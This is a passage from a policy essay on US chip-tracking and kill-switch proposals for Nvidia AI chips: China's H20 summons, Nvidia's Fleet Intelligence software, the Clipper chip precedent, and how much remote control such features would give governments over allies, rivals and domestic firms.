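Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025) carries the Reuters account, in which two people with direct knowledge of the tactic said it applied only to selected shipments under investigation. Five others in the server supply chain knew of trackers in servers from companies such as Dell and Super Micro, which contained Nvidia and AMD chips. In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers themselves. BIS is typically involved, and US investigators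 have used similar devices for decades to follow other controlled goods, such as aircraft parts.

All these sources were anonymous, and Reuters could not establish how often the authorities had used trackers. But one source had seen images and videos of resellers removing them, which makes the basic story more credible. Dell said it was not aware of any such government initiative. Nvidia said, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products."

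Nvidia's reply is consistent with the Reuters story, because the trackers are separate devices added after Nvidia has made the chips. A reseller who finds one can remove it by hand, and the chip works as before. A tracker reports where a box or server is without needing the chip's secret key or any change to its firmware, and nothing in the Reuters account suggests that it could stop the chip.

The trackers also went into shipments that investigators thought might carry restricted chips to China illegally, whereas the regulator was asking about a chip that Nvidia had designed for legal sale there. The Reuters story is therefore not evidence against the H20. It does give Chinese buyers a good reason to open any server that Americans have handled, since US authorities have evidently been willing to hide devices inside some of them.

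### Chinese buying after the summons

Beijing soon began to discourage purchases of the H20. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that the authorities had sent notices to a range of companies over the previous few weeks. The guidance was strongest for government and national security work, whether by state enterprises or private firms.

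Chinese commentators wanted more scrutiny, and some said similar probes could extend to other American chips, according to Asia Times. In September 2025, China's market regulator announced that Nvidia had violated the terms of a 2020 antitrust review. The Congressional Research Service says China also effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market.

H20 sales never recovered. By late October 2025 Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from H20s under the new licences, according to Game Industry Library's (2025) summary of its quarterly filing, or about 1% of what it had earned from the chip in the quarter to April. The summons can't fully explain the low sales, because only a few of Nvidia's Chinese customers had received licences by late August. But the notices gave even those customers a reason not to buy.

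Washington then offered a better chip, the H200. According to JD Supra, BIS put President Trump's December decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with a rule that replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review of applications. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, says the H200 is six times as powerful as the other American chips allowed for sale to China.

Even so, Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by 24 February, a Commerce Department official told Congress (Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)). Beijing was encouraging companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary", according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*.

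Beijing seems to have softened its position by July, when FDD described reports that China was easing its stance for some buyers to reduce the strain on its AI companies. The first H200s shipped to China in the quarter to 26 July. They made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue, or under $890 million, according to TNW's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026). In November Nvidia still assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China in its forecast for the next quarter (secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026)).

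### Security, bargaining or domestic chips?

Beijing may have been sincerely worried about the H20. The strict guidance for government work fits that explanation, and so does the timing. China had imported the H20 on a huge scale without a public complaint of this kind. The chip had changed little by July 2025, but American lawmakers and the White House were now openly discussing how to track chips. On 21 July, ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had also published a warning about backdoors in foreign chips and devices. It described manufacturers remotely switching on cameras and microphones, which an H20 doesn't have, so it was a general warning rather than evidence about the chip.

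The timing fits a bargaining explanation equally well. Chen (2025) notes in *For Nvidia* that the summons came days after US-China trade talks in Stockholm and two weeks after Washington reopened H20 sales. The Congressional Research Service suggested in September 2025 that China might use its "purported security concerns" to press for technology disclosures and more advanced chips, but it had no inside account of the decision. If China wanted a better chip, the H200 was a large concession, yet Beijing discouraged purchases of that too.

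Promoting domestic chips explains more of what happened after the summons. A government trying to build up Huawei and its competitors would discourage American chips in general but make exceptions where Chinese companies couldn't manage without them. According to CSIS, the market research firm TrendForce projected that domestic suppliers would have half of China's AI chip market in 2026. State media were still making the case for domestic chips late that year. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, published in the state-run *Global Times* on 30 November 2026, Tao quoted Chinese analysts who said that demand for affordable AI services could speed up the shift to domestic chips.

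These motives are compatible, and officials in different parts of the Chinese government may have had different ones. But it is hard to believe that fear of a backdoor was decisive for ordinary commercial buyers, because Beijing reportedly let some companies buy the H200 without announcing that Nvidia had fixed anything. The H200 belongs to the same family of chips as the H20, and Nvidia signs the firmware for both, so finding a backdoor in the H20 would have given Beijing reason to suspect the H200 too.

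## Is a location feature a backdoor, as Nvidia has argued?

Nvidia answered the summons with a denial and argued that no chip should ever have a backdoor or a kill switch. Opponents of the Chip Security Act have used much the same reasoning against location checks. The argument is strong against remote shutdown, but much weaker against a signed reply that shows roughly where a chip is. Nvidia seems to accept this difference in practice, since by December 2026 it had decided to require some foreign customers to run software that reports location.

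### Nvidia's essay of August 2025

Nvidia published the argument in an essay on its website within a week of the summons. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies the author as David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official.

In his essay for Nvidia, Reber opposes built-in controls that could disable the company's chips without the user's knowledge and consent. He never mentions location verification. The closest he comes is accepting phone-finding features, as long as they are optional and the user controls them. Nvidia made the distinction between tracking and backdoors less clear in December 2025, when it announced its own monitoring software and listed "hardware tracking technology" alongside kill switches and backdoors as things its chips do not have.

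Reber argues that a built-in control is a single point of failure. Good security uses several layers so that one mistake can't bring down the whole system, whereas a kill switch gives attackers one thing to capture. This is a fair criticism of operating licences, because losing the signing keys could stop every chip. But it doesn't apply to a simple ping check. If every landmark server failed, the chips would keep working and the system would lose only some location records.

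Nvidia's chips already have a single point of failure in the key that signs their firmware. Someone who stole that key could sign firmware that disabled chips or spied on their owners, and chips would accept it as genuine if their owners installed it. Nvidia takes this risk because letting chips run unsigned firmware would be worse. This shows that even Nvidia weighs such risks against the benefits, though it isn't a reason to add a second weak point.

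Reber also argues that attackers will find any deliberate weakness, so building one in would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Reber cites Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in ordinary processors that could let a malicious program read other programs' data. Companies and governments hurried to fix those flaws, and Reber thinks it makes no sense to create new ones on purpose. This argument is persuasive about kill switches, because an attacker who took control of one could do serious damage just by using it as intended. It is less so about location checks, because using one as intended would only show an attacker roughly where some chips were.

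The greater danger from a location check is a programming error. The chip has to read a message from outside, and attackers often break into computers through flaws in the code that reads messages. This is why R Street worries about opening a network path to the part of the chip that holds its keys. Designers could reduce the risk by having the chip accept only a fixed-length number, passed on by the owner's computer, but they couldn't eliminate it.

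Reber compares a hardware kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Reber sees optional software for diagnostics and performance monitoring as different because customers know about it and agree to it.

This contrast conflates two distinctions, between hardware and software and between compulsory and optional. A government could require a location check done entirely in software. A chip can also have an optional hardware feature, such as Nvidia's confidential computing, which customers can turn on to protect their data from whoever operates the machine. The most important questions for the owner are whether they can refuse the feature and what it can do to the chip. Reber's essay doesn't discuss compulsory software that can only report, which is roughly what Nvidia itself later required.

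### What went wrong with the Clipper chip

Reber's main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The National Security Agency designed it to encrypt phone calls but let investigators with legal authority decrypt them.

Each Clipper chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The block contained the chip's serial number, an encrypted copy of the key for that call, and a 16-bit checksum that the receiving chip used to check that the block was genuine. Investigators could read the serial number, ask the two agencies for their halves of the chip's key, and recover the key for the call. To stop people from leaving the block out, the receiving chip refused to decrypt anything if the checksum was wrong.

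In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that the checksum was too short. Sixteen bits have only 65,536 values, so a user could keep trying random blocks until the chip accepted one. This took about 42 minutes on average with the prototype card he tested, which was too slow for starting a phone call but practical for email. The receiving chip would then decrypt the message normally, but investigators who opened the block would find only gibberish.

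Blaze's attack let users keep the government's encryption while blocking the government's access. It didn't let anyone read other people's messages. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the Chip Security Act, says the flaw allowed "unauthorized access" through the backdoor, which is nearly the reverse of what Blaze found. Nvidia's summary, that the flaws could have let malicious parties tamper with the software, is also misleading about this attack.

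The closest equivalent for an AI chip would be a smuggler who fools the landmark server, so Blaze's result is better evidence that a location check might fail to catch smugglers than that it would endanger honest owners. The comparison is limited because modern digital signatures are hundreds of bits long, and guessing one at random would take longer than the age of the universe. But Blaze exploited a weak rule that Clipper's designers had built around its encryption, without breaking the encryption itself. Someone attacking a location check would probably take a similar approach and look for a stolen key or a mistaken assumption about how quickly the chip can reply.

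Other problems with Clipper are more relevant to kill switches. The agencies' stored keys were a tempting target because a thief with both halves of a chip's key could have decrypted its calls. The signing key for operating licences would be a similar target. A landmark server, by contrast, can check replies using only the chips' public keys, which can't be used to impersonate the chips.

Clipper also had trouble winning customers. Only one commercial phone ever contained it, according to the Center. Foreign buyers in particular had little reason to want a phone that Washington could tap, and some may feel the same about a chip that reports to an American server for location checks, even if the reports are harmless.

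### Which security objections apply to a location check

The Center's case against the Chip Security Act is broader than Nvidia's because it covers location checks as well as disabling. Luke O'Grady wrote it in response to the first versions of the bill. American and allied customers use the same chips as everyone else, so an attacker who found a flaw in the check might be able to locate chips in military, government or business systems. The Center also fears that an attacker could get in through the check and disable the chips, and that people could die if hospitals or critical infrastructure depended on them.

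An attacker could shut chips down through a location check only by exploiting a flaw serious enough to give them control of the firmware. Such a flaw is possible, but any feature that handles outside messages carries the same risk. The added danger depends on how much new code the check needs and how well the makers isolate it from everything else. A check that mostly reuses the chip's existing attestation code should add less risk than one written from scratch.

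The Center overstated its case when it claimed that manufacturers would "in effect" be installing a kill switch. The Senate bill only ordered a study of ways to modify smuggled chips and left the decision to the Commerce Secretary. But it was reasonable to worry about what that study would lead to.

The table shows how the main objections apply to a location check that only reports and to an off-switch such as an operating licence.

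| Objection | Location check | Off-switch |
|---|---|---|
| One stolen or lost key could affect many chips | A thief with one chip's key can impersonate that chip | Losing the licensing key could stop every chip; a thief could issue unlimited licences |
| An attacker could shut down vital systems | Only through a serious flaw in the code | By using the feature as designed |
| The feature could expose customers | Yes, especially if someone steals the location records | Somewhat, because licence requests show which chips are in use |
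| Old chips may keep known flaws | Yes, if owners don't install updates | Yes, and an update can't repair faulty circuits |
| Foreign customers may buy other chips | Probably some | Probably more |
| Smugglers may get round it | Yes, by disconnecting the chip | Harder, because a disconnected chip eventually stops |

The off-switch's main advantage is that it works against a smuggler who disconnects the chip, because the chip stops by default. That default also makes the off-switch dangerous.

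The Center also doubts that location data would be useful without more context, since a chip in Singapore could belong to Google's cloud or to a Chinese shell company. The Center is right, and better timing would not fix this, but it is an objection to relying on location alone rather than a security problem.

O'Grady's prediction about overhead looks weaker now. The Center expected location checks to need extra components, electricity and processing, which could slow the development of advanced AI. But Nvidia had working location software by late 2025 that needed no new components. The checks also take very little processing time. If signing a reply takes one millisecond and the chip does it once an hour, the check uses about one part in 3.6 million of the chip's time.

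### What a signed reply gives away

Supporters of location checks reply that the chip discloses very little. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the check would confirm only a chip's approximate region, and that companies already collect far more revealing data. For example, operators record each chip's power use and temperature, and patterns in power use could reveal when a customer is training a model.

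The feature's low precision also limits what it could reveal about a chip's location. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That might not be enough to tell a data centre in southern Johor from one in Singapore, let alone guide someone to a particular building.

If a chip's reply to a landmark server uses ordinary attestation, it reveals the chip's identity and firmware version as well as its location. Someone who collected these replies could pick out the chips running old firmware with known flaws. A designer could avoid this by encrypting the reply so that only the landmark server can read it, or by leaving out the firmware version when only the location is needed.

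A spy looking for an ally's military computing centre would learn more from a record of where each chip should be, and who should have it, than from any number of timed replies to pings. The Chip Security Act would allow the Commerce Department to keep such a record even if every company chose inspections instead of pings, so rejecting location software would not remove this risk, and the record would need strong protection either way.

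The comparison with existing monitoring also has a weakness, because customers choose to send Nvidia temperature readings, usually to keep their machines running. The same customers might reasonably object to sending a smaller amount of data if a foreign government could demand it. But that objection is about who has power over the customer, and it would remain even if the software were perfectly secure.

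### Nvidia's own location software

In May 2025, when Reuters reported Foster's plans for tracking chips, Nvidia had publicly claimed it could not track its products after selling them. Before the end of the year, it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in.

The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that Nvidia had been demonstrating the software privately for several months. The software would be an optional update that used the chip's confidential computing functions and, like the ping checks described earlier, a time delay in communications. Nvidia's chips therefore already contained the hardware needed for a location check, which was there for another purpose.

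Nvidia's public announcement in December 2025 emphasised that the software would help data centre operators watch for overheating, wasted capacity and failing parts. It could also group machines by physical location on a dashboard. The Decoder noted that Nvidia officially described the tool as a way to monitor the health and inventory of a customer's chips. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country the chips were in, but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling.

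The tool works through an agent, a small program that the customer installs on the server containing the chips. The agent collects readings on the chips and sends them to an online service that Nvidia hosts. Nvidia says the agent cannot change the chips' settings or underlying operations. The company promised to publish the agent's source code so that customers could inspect it.

Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026, for free and under the name Fleet Intelligence, as Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports. According to a summary on daily.dev, the agent was open source by then, and the service could use attestation to verify Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

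Open source code protects honest customers well because they can check that the agent doesn't accept commands to slow or stop a chip. But a dishonest customer can use the same code to write a fake version that reports whatever the customer wants. The location check is therefore reliable against smugglers only if the chip itself signs the important part of the reply.

This could be a problem for the H200 in Johor, which belongs to an older generation than Blackwell. Its owner could presumably still install the agent and send readings, but if Nvidia hasn't extended the attestation service to that generation, the report would depend much more on the server operator's honesty. Many of the chips already abroad are from this older generation.

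The tool was optional in December 2025, which limited its value against smuggling even on new chips. TechSpot raised this doubt at the time. A company planning to ship its servers to Shenzhen would have no reason to opt in.

### "Potentially infeasible"

When the Semiconductor Industry Association made this criticism of the bill's tracking mandates, its member Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, had been demonstrating its location software for more than three months. The association also speaks for other chipmakers, some of which may have been further behind, and a demonstration doesn't prove that a system will work on every chip in every country. But the association's statement was a poor guide to what Nvidia could do.

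This also makes it more believable that Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Foster they could meet the bill's requirements. MIT Technology Review, which interviewed Foster, judged that the remark went further than anything Nvidia had said publicly, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). As a cosponsor, Foster has an interest in presenting the bill as practical, but the reported remark fits what Nvidia had already built.

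Nvidia could consistently have told Foster that location checks were possible while opposing a law that required them, because a feature can be feasible without being safe or worth having. The two positions conflict only where the industry presented its objection as technical. Foster didn't ask Nvidia's representatives why the company wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily, so the account doesn't establish what their real objection was.

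Nvidia has a better argument based on the stricter bill Foster intends to introduce in 2027, which would require licences to operate advanced chips. If those licences worked like Petrie's, the bill would impose a kill switch. Location checks don't automatically lead to operating licences, but Foster, one of the checks' leading supporters in Congress, wants both. Nvidia has good reason to worry that agreeing to location checks would make operating licences harder to resist.

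### The requirement of November 2026

Nvidia changed its position on 30 November 2026, when it announced that specialised foreign cloud providers would have to use Fleet Intelligence, partly to support BIS audits. It also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no start date.

The announcement followed reports of a narrower policy. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Martin (2026) says in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia's other new compliance measures will also affect its business partners abroad, especially in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

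Three days later Jensen Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee, which was also investigating his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed. He testified that Nvidia had developed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". A year earlier Nvidia had presented it mainly as a way to keep data centres running well. Huang added that no company could stop smuggling alone. Computers containing Nvidia's chips pass through many firms, and he told senators that there were "leakages" along the way (Decoding Fox News, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, 2026).

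The tool might have helped Nvidia investigate Megaspeed, a company it stopped selling to in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia examine some of the boxes. If every chip had been required to send a signed reply, Nvidia could have compared the replies with its sales records and asked about each missing chip. A customer could still have claimed that some chips were broken or in storage, but it would have had to account for specific serial numbers.

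Fleet Intelligence is still small. Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone imported. It is also a tool for customers that Nvidia knows about, and a broker who buys through a front company may never appear on its list. Huang's word "detect" therefore seems justified for chips at participating companies, but "prevent" is more doubtful, unless the prospect of a missing reply deters customers from reselling their chips.

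### Whether the software is still opt-in, and whether it can stop a chip

Fleet Intelligence may still be optional for most of Nvidia's customers, but it is now effectively mandatory for the cloud firms covered by the new requirement. They can decline to install the agent, and could presumably remove it later, but they may lose their supply of new chips if they refuse. Few of them could easily buy equivalent chips elsewhere, because Nvidia has such a large share of the market.

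This means the tool no longer fits Reber's description of harmless software as optional and under the user's control. The owner still knows about it and can read its code, and Nvidia hasn't built a new control into the hardware. But the customer must now consent in order to do business. The customer also can't have full control of the data, since a location report would be worthless in a BIS audit if the customer could edit it.

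The software still isn't a backdoor in the sense used here. It is not hidden, the owner can remove it, and it sends readings out without giving Nvidia a way to change the chip. A location check that Congress required in firmware would be closer to a backdoor, because the owner might be unable to remove it. If the check could only answer a challenge, "mandatory reporting" would be a more accurate name than "backdoor". If it could also receive commands, load new code or copy the customer's data, Nvidia's original objection would apply in full.

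Fleet Intelligence, as Nvidia describes it, only reports and cannot stop a chip. A later version of the agent could change that, and a customer who had to install every new version would be less able to refuse it. For now, customers can inspect the published code for such a change. Nvidia's real power over the firms that must use the tool is commercial. It could end sales to Megaspeed, but doing so did not switch off the chips Megaspeed already had.

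## Would these features give a government control over computing power that it lacks now?

The US government can already decide who may buy Nvidia's chips, and in June 2026 it made an AI company withdraw two models within hours. But it can't shut down a chip that a foreign company has bought and installed. A location check wouldn't give it that ability, but an off-switch would. How much power the switch added would depend heavily on whom the government wanted to use it against.

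### The argument and its premises

The worry that a chip feature would give a government too much control rests on five premises:

1. The feature is on much of the world's advanced computing power.
2. The government can command whoever holds the keys.
3. Owners can't refuse the feature or remove it.
4. Neither law nor politics would stop the government from using it.
5. Using it would achieve something that the government's existing powers can't.

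If all five premises are true, the feature gives the government new control over computing power it doesn't own. If only the fifth is false, the government already has that control, so the feature makes little difference. The conclusion is weaker for a location check that only reports, even if all five premises are true, because the government would learn about the chips but couldn't do anything to them.

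*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contains a well-known version of this worry. The paper, by 19 authors from OpenAI, Oxford, Cambridge and elsewhere, mostly argues in favour of governing AI through chips, and it explores remote enforcement in hardware as one option. But it also notes that control over computing is now spread fairly widely, and warns that giving a central authority control over large amounts of it would carry "serious risks". Someone could manipulate a kill switch, monitoring records would attract thieves, and companies might try to use the state's power for their own ends. The paper adds that centralised power has historically helped governments to suppress dissent and entrench inequality.

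The warning is somewhat more credible because it was written by people who favor the general approach. But it is broad and includes no estimate of how likely abuse is. Most of the political risks it lists could follow from any central control over computing, with or without a feature in the chip.

### How much computing power the features would reach

Location checks cover only a small part of the world's AI chips so far. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is on more than 100,000 chips, while Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China alone has the equivalent of about 2 million H100s. Nobody has shown that any AI chip on the market has an off-switch like the ones Petrie designed.

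This could change quickly because new chips soon outweigh old ones. Suppose the total computing power of Nvidia's chips keeps doubling every ten months, as in the research Petrie cites, and every new chip has the feature from some starting date. After *t* months, the share of that computing power with the feature is

share = 1 − 2<sup>−t/10</sup>

By this calculation, the share of computing power with these features would reach 50% after ten months, 75% after 20 and about 94% after 40. It would grow more slowly under the Chip Security Act, which leaves out chips inside the United States, unless Nvidia put the same firmware on everything it sold. The calculation excludes Google's and Huawei's chips.

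Ansari argues that rules built into hardware are practical only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and thinks that window is narrowing. Features that could enforce such rules would take years to develop and spread, perhaps about as long as the window stays open. By the time a government had a dependable off-switch, its rivals might no longer need the chips that contained it. That depends on how fast China's chipmakers catch up, which is hard to forecast.

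### Commanding the company that holds the keys

A government that can give orders to the company holding a chip's keys doesn't need to hold them itself. Washington has strong leverage over Nvidia, an American company that needs export licences for much of its foreign business. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that when Nvidia announced its location requirement in November 2026, it also said that its chief security officer and a new vice president for intelligence and national security work would report directly to Jensen Huang. A Korean news report, *엔비디아, 中 AI칩 우회로 차단…"위치 확인 의무화* (박, 2026), adds that Nvidia will apply the Commerce Department's new remote-access rule worldwide. Nvidia is clearly working hard to satisfy Washington, though none of this shows that it would shut down a customer's chips on request.

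A government that can give Nvidia orders can't necessarily control the chips Nvidia has sold. To stop the H200 in Johor today, Nvidia would need new firmware and the owner's cooperation. If the chip needed an operating licence, officials could stop it by telling the issuer not to renew the licence. No new engineering would be needed, so the company would find the order easier to obey and harder to resist.

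A case from another industry shows this kind of control in practice. CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian troops had taken nearly $5 million worth of farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, and moved some of it to Chechnya. The machines' GPS showed where they were, but the thieves couldn't use them because someone had locked them remotely. CNN's unnamed source said the thieves seemed to be looking for help to get around the lock, and might make some money from spare parts even if they failed.

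In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips, had assured Dutch officials that it could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. This account also relied on unnamed sources, and no one has publicly tested the claim.

Both cases support the premise that a maker or dealer can keep control over expensive equipment after selling it. They are weaker evidence of abuse, because in each the remote control would protect the rightful owner from someone who had seized the machine. The closest equivalent for AI chips is disabling a server stolen from a company in Johor. But if the Malaysian company still had its server and Washington wanted to put pressure on Malaysia, the same lock would work against the company. A customer who welcomes the protection against theft has no technical guarantee that the lock won't be used this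 way.

The premise that owners can't refuse is more likely to hold for law-abiding companies, which want to keep buying from Nvidia, than for the smugglers these features are supposed to catch.

### How Anthropic came to withdraw two models

The best recent evidence about legal and political restraint comes from a US export-control directive on AI models rather than chips. On 12 June 2026, the government directed Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and only a limited group could use it. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers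 to be sure of complying.

ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that the models were already offline by 10:29 that evening. Within about five hours, an order aimed at foreigners had also cut off Americans' access to the models.

Anthropic thought the concern was a way of getting around Fable's safeguards, but said the letter gave no details and that it had received only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a demonstration and thought other companies' models could do the same things. This is Anthropic's account, and the Commerce Department didn't immediately respond to questions. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review. They had lasted 18 days. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude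 Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the restrictions the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model (one of the most capable models available).

The legal restraints that people expected to matter did not stop the Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for reviewing new models and expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, published four days before the directive, predicted that courts would immediately block a permit system without a plausible basis in statute. That may well be true, but the department used export-control powers it already had rather than setting up a permit system, and Anthropic complied the same evening.

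On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and less than two weeks later the government reportedly approved a wider release. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice, with the treatment of Anthropic serving as an implicit threat. Fear is a plausible reason for OpenAI's agreement, but Conner can't show that it was the actual one. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), written for Lawfare in October, notes that the government still hadn't published its framework, so it was unclear even which models the framework covered.

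Critics also suspected a political motive, because the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. Adam Thierer said in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priority seemed to have become "taking down Anthropic". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said it was hard to tell whether the government was worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company it disliked. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate and another administration might have done the same.

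For chips, the case supports the premises that the government can command a company and that the restraints on it are weak, at least for a few weeks. It counts against the premise that a chip feature adds something new, because the government switched off two of the most advanced models in the world without one. The shutdown worked because customers used the models through an online service that Anthropic could turn off, but Nvidia has no such service for the chips it has sold.

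### What existing levers leave running

The powers governments already have over computing differ mainly in what they let the target keep. The table shows how each would apply to the Malaysian cloud company in Johor.

| Lever | What the company loses | What it keeps | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing sales | Future chips | Every chip it has | Nvidia and other sellers |
| Withholding updates and support | Security fixes, new software and repairs | Chips running old software | Nvidia and the server maker |
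| Cutting off cloud service | Rented computing, at once | Its own chips | The cloud provider |
| Ordering an AI company to withdraw a model | That model | Its chips and other models | The AI company |
| Location record | Secrecy about its chips | Full use of them | The company itself, or an inspector |
| Off-switch | Use of its chips | Hardware that doesn't work | Whoever issues licences or commands |

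Refusing to sell chips to a country works slowly, but it can greatly reduce that country's share of the world's AI computing power. Suppose a country has 10% of the total and can't buy any more, while the total doubles every ten months. Its share falls to 5% after ten months and 2.5% after 20. Its existing data centres would still run, so hospitals and banks there would keep the AI services they already had. An off-switch would end those services as soon as the licences ran out.

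A seller also has influence over chips it has already delivered, because its customers may want to buy more. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly set a rule that foreign cloud providers must earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). A firm that earned $60 million of its $100 million revenue from Chinese customers would have to drop about $22 million of that business or find roughly as much elsewhere. This changes who uses existing chips, which a location check can't do. The Commerce Department can publicly apply similar pressure. In the same month it put Megaspeed and a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba on an export-control list, as 박 reports.

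Withholding updates is less disruptive at first. The chips keep running, but known security flaws go unfixed and new software may not support the chips. This would be a serious problem for a bank within months, but less serious for a military laboratory on an isolated network.

Ending cloud service is the closest thing to a kill switch that already exists. A provider can end a customer's access in minutes, and the customer has no chip to fall back on. This gave the US government one reason to prefer that Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips rather than smuggle them.

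These powers therefore leave a fairly specific gap, which is that the US government can't quickly stop chips that other people own and operate themselves. Only an off-switch would let it do that.

### Against a rival state

The U.S. government would learn little from a location record about chips it had licensed for China, since it already knows which country they are in. For smuggled chips, the record would mainly be useful for showing where each one went missing, which could help investigators close the smuggling route but wouldn't recover any computing power already in China.

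An off-switch would do much more to deter future smuggling, because a chip that stopped working within weeks would be worth little more than its parts to a commercial buyer.

The extra power over chips sold openly to China is probably smaller than it seems. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 even though nobody had shown that it contained a kill switch, so it would presumably keep chips with a known switch out of anything important. Washington could then turn off only the computing power that Beijing was willing to lose. Chinese officials would also see a mass shutdown during a crisis as a hostile act, and it could surprise them only once, because no Chinese buyer would depend on the chips afterward.

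CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* argues that even limited tracking helps Beijing make its case for self-reliance. The claim fits China's behaviour since the summons, but Beijing was building up its own chipmakers long before anyone proposed a tracking law, so tracking probably did no more than speed up that policy.

### Against an ally

Companies in allied countries are easier targets because they obey the rules, staying connected, installing updates and letting inspectors in. A record of chip locations in an allied country would be a fairly complete inventory of its computing power, including how much its universities, banks and armed forces had. An ally might tolerate this if it received the same information about American data centres, but the Chip Security Act doesn't offer that.

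An off-switch would put immediate pressure on services already running, which refusing sales can't do. Washington might never need to use it. In a trade dispute, a government whose hospitals depended on weekly license renewals from an American office would have to consider what would happen if the renewals stopped, even if nobody in Washington had mentioned it.

Similar concerns have already affected weapons sales. CSIS notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have cancelled or reconsidered purchases of the American F-35 fighter, partly because they worried about US control through its software. Cost and a general wish for independence also played a part, so these decisions don't show how much a suspected kill switch mattered on its own. They do suggest that a seller can lose sales over a suspected switch even if nobody has shown that it exists.

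CSIS expects chip companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit if American chips come with enforcement features, because buyers may see those companies as more neutral. CSIS seems right about the direction but optimistic about the timing. Few buyers can find a real substitute for Nvidia's best chips, whereas a country that turns down the F-35 can buy another capable fighter. In the short term, allies would probably have to accept the feature and resent it. The US government's power would be greatest in the first few years and would shrink as allies found or built alternatives.

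CSIS also suggests a milder approach, in which foreign firms volunteer for verification in return for easier access to American technology. This would produce much of the same location data and offend allied governments less. But a voluntary scheme can become hard to refuse, as Fleet Intelligence has for some cloud firms.

### Against a domestic company

A location record would add little inside the United States. Large data centres are easy to notice, and their owners already deal with local planners, power companies and tax officials. The government can also send a company a legal demand for information.

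A government can also order a company to stop, as Anthropic found. An off-switch would make a practical difference mainly if the company refused. It would also be cruder than an order. An order against one model leaves the company's chips free for other work, while disabling the chips would stop everything running on them, perhaps including other customers' work.

The exception is a model that no company controls. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download and run the model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that the developer then loses control of it. An order like the one Anthropic received would come too late. The government also has less legal power here. According to *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026), Supreme Court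 rulings have left it only a narrow path to regulating these models.

A government that badly wanted to stop people running such a model might therefore become interested in the chips. Officials couldn't use an ordinary operating licence to block one model and allow others, so they would have to disable whole machines or demand chips that reported what they were computing. Either would be much more intrusive than anything in the Chip Security Act.

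### Against the opponents of a captured government

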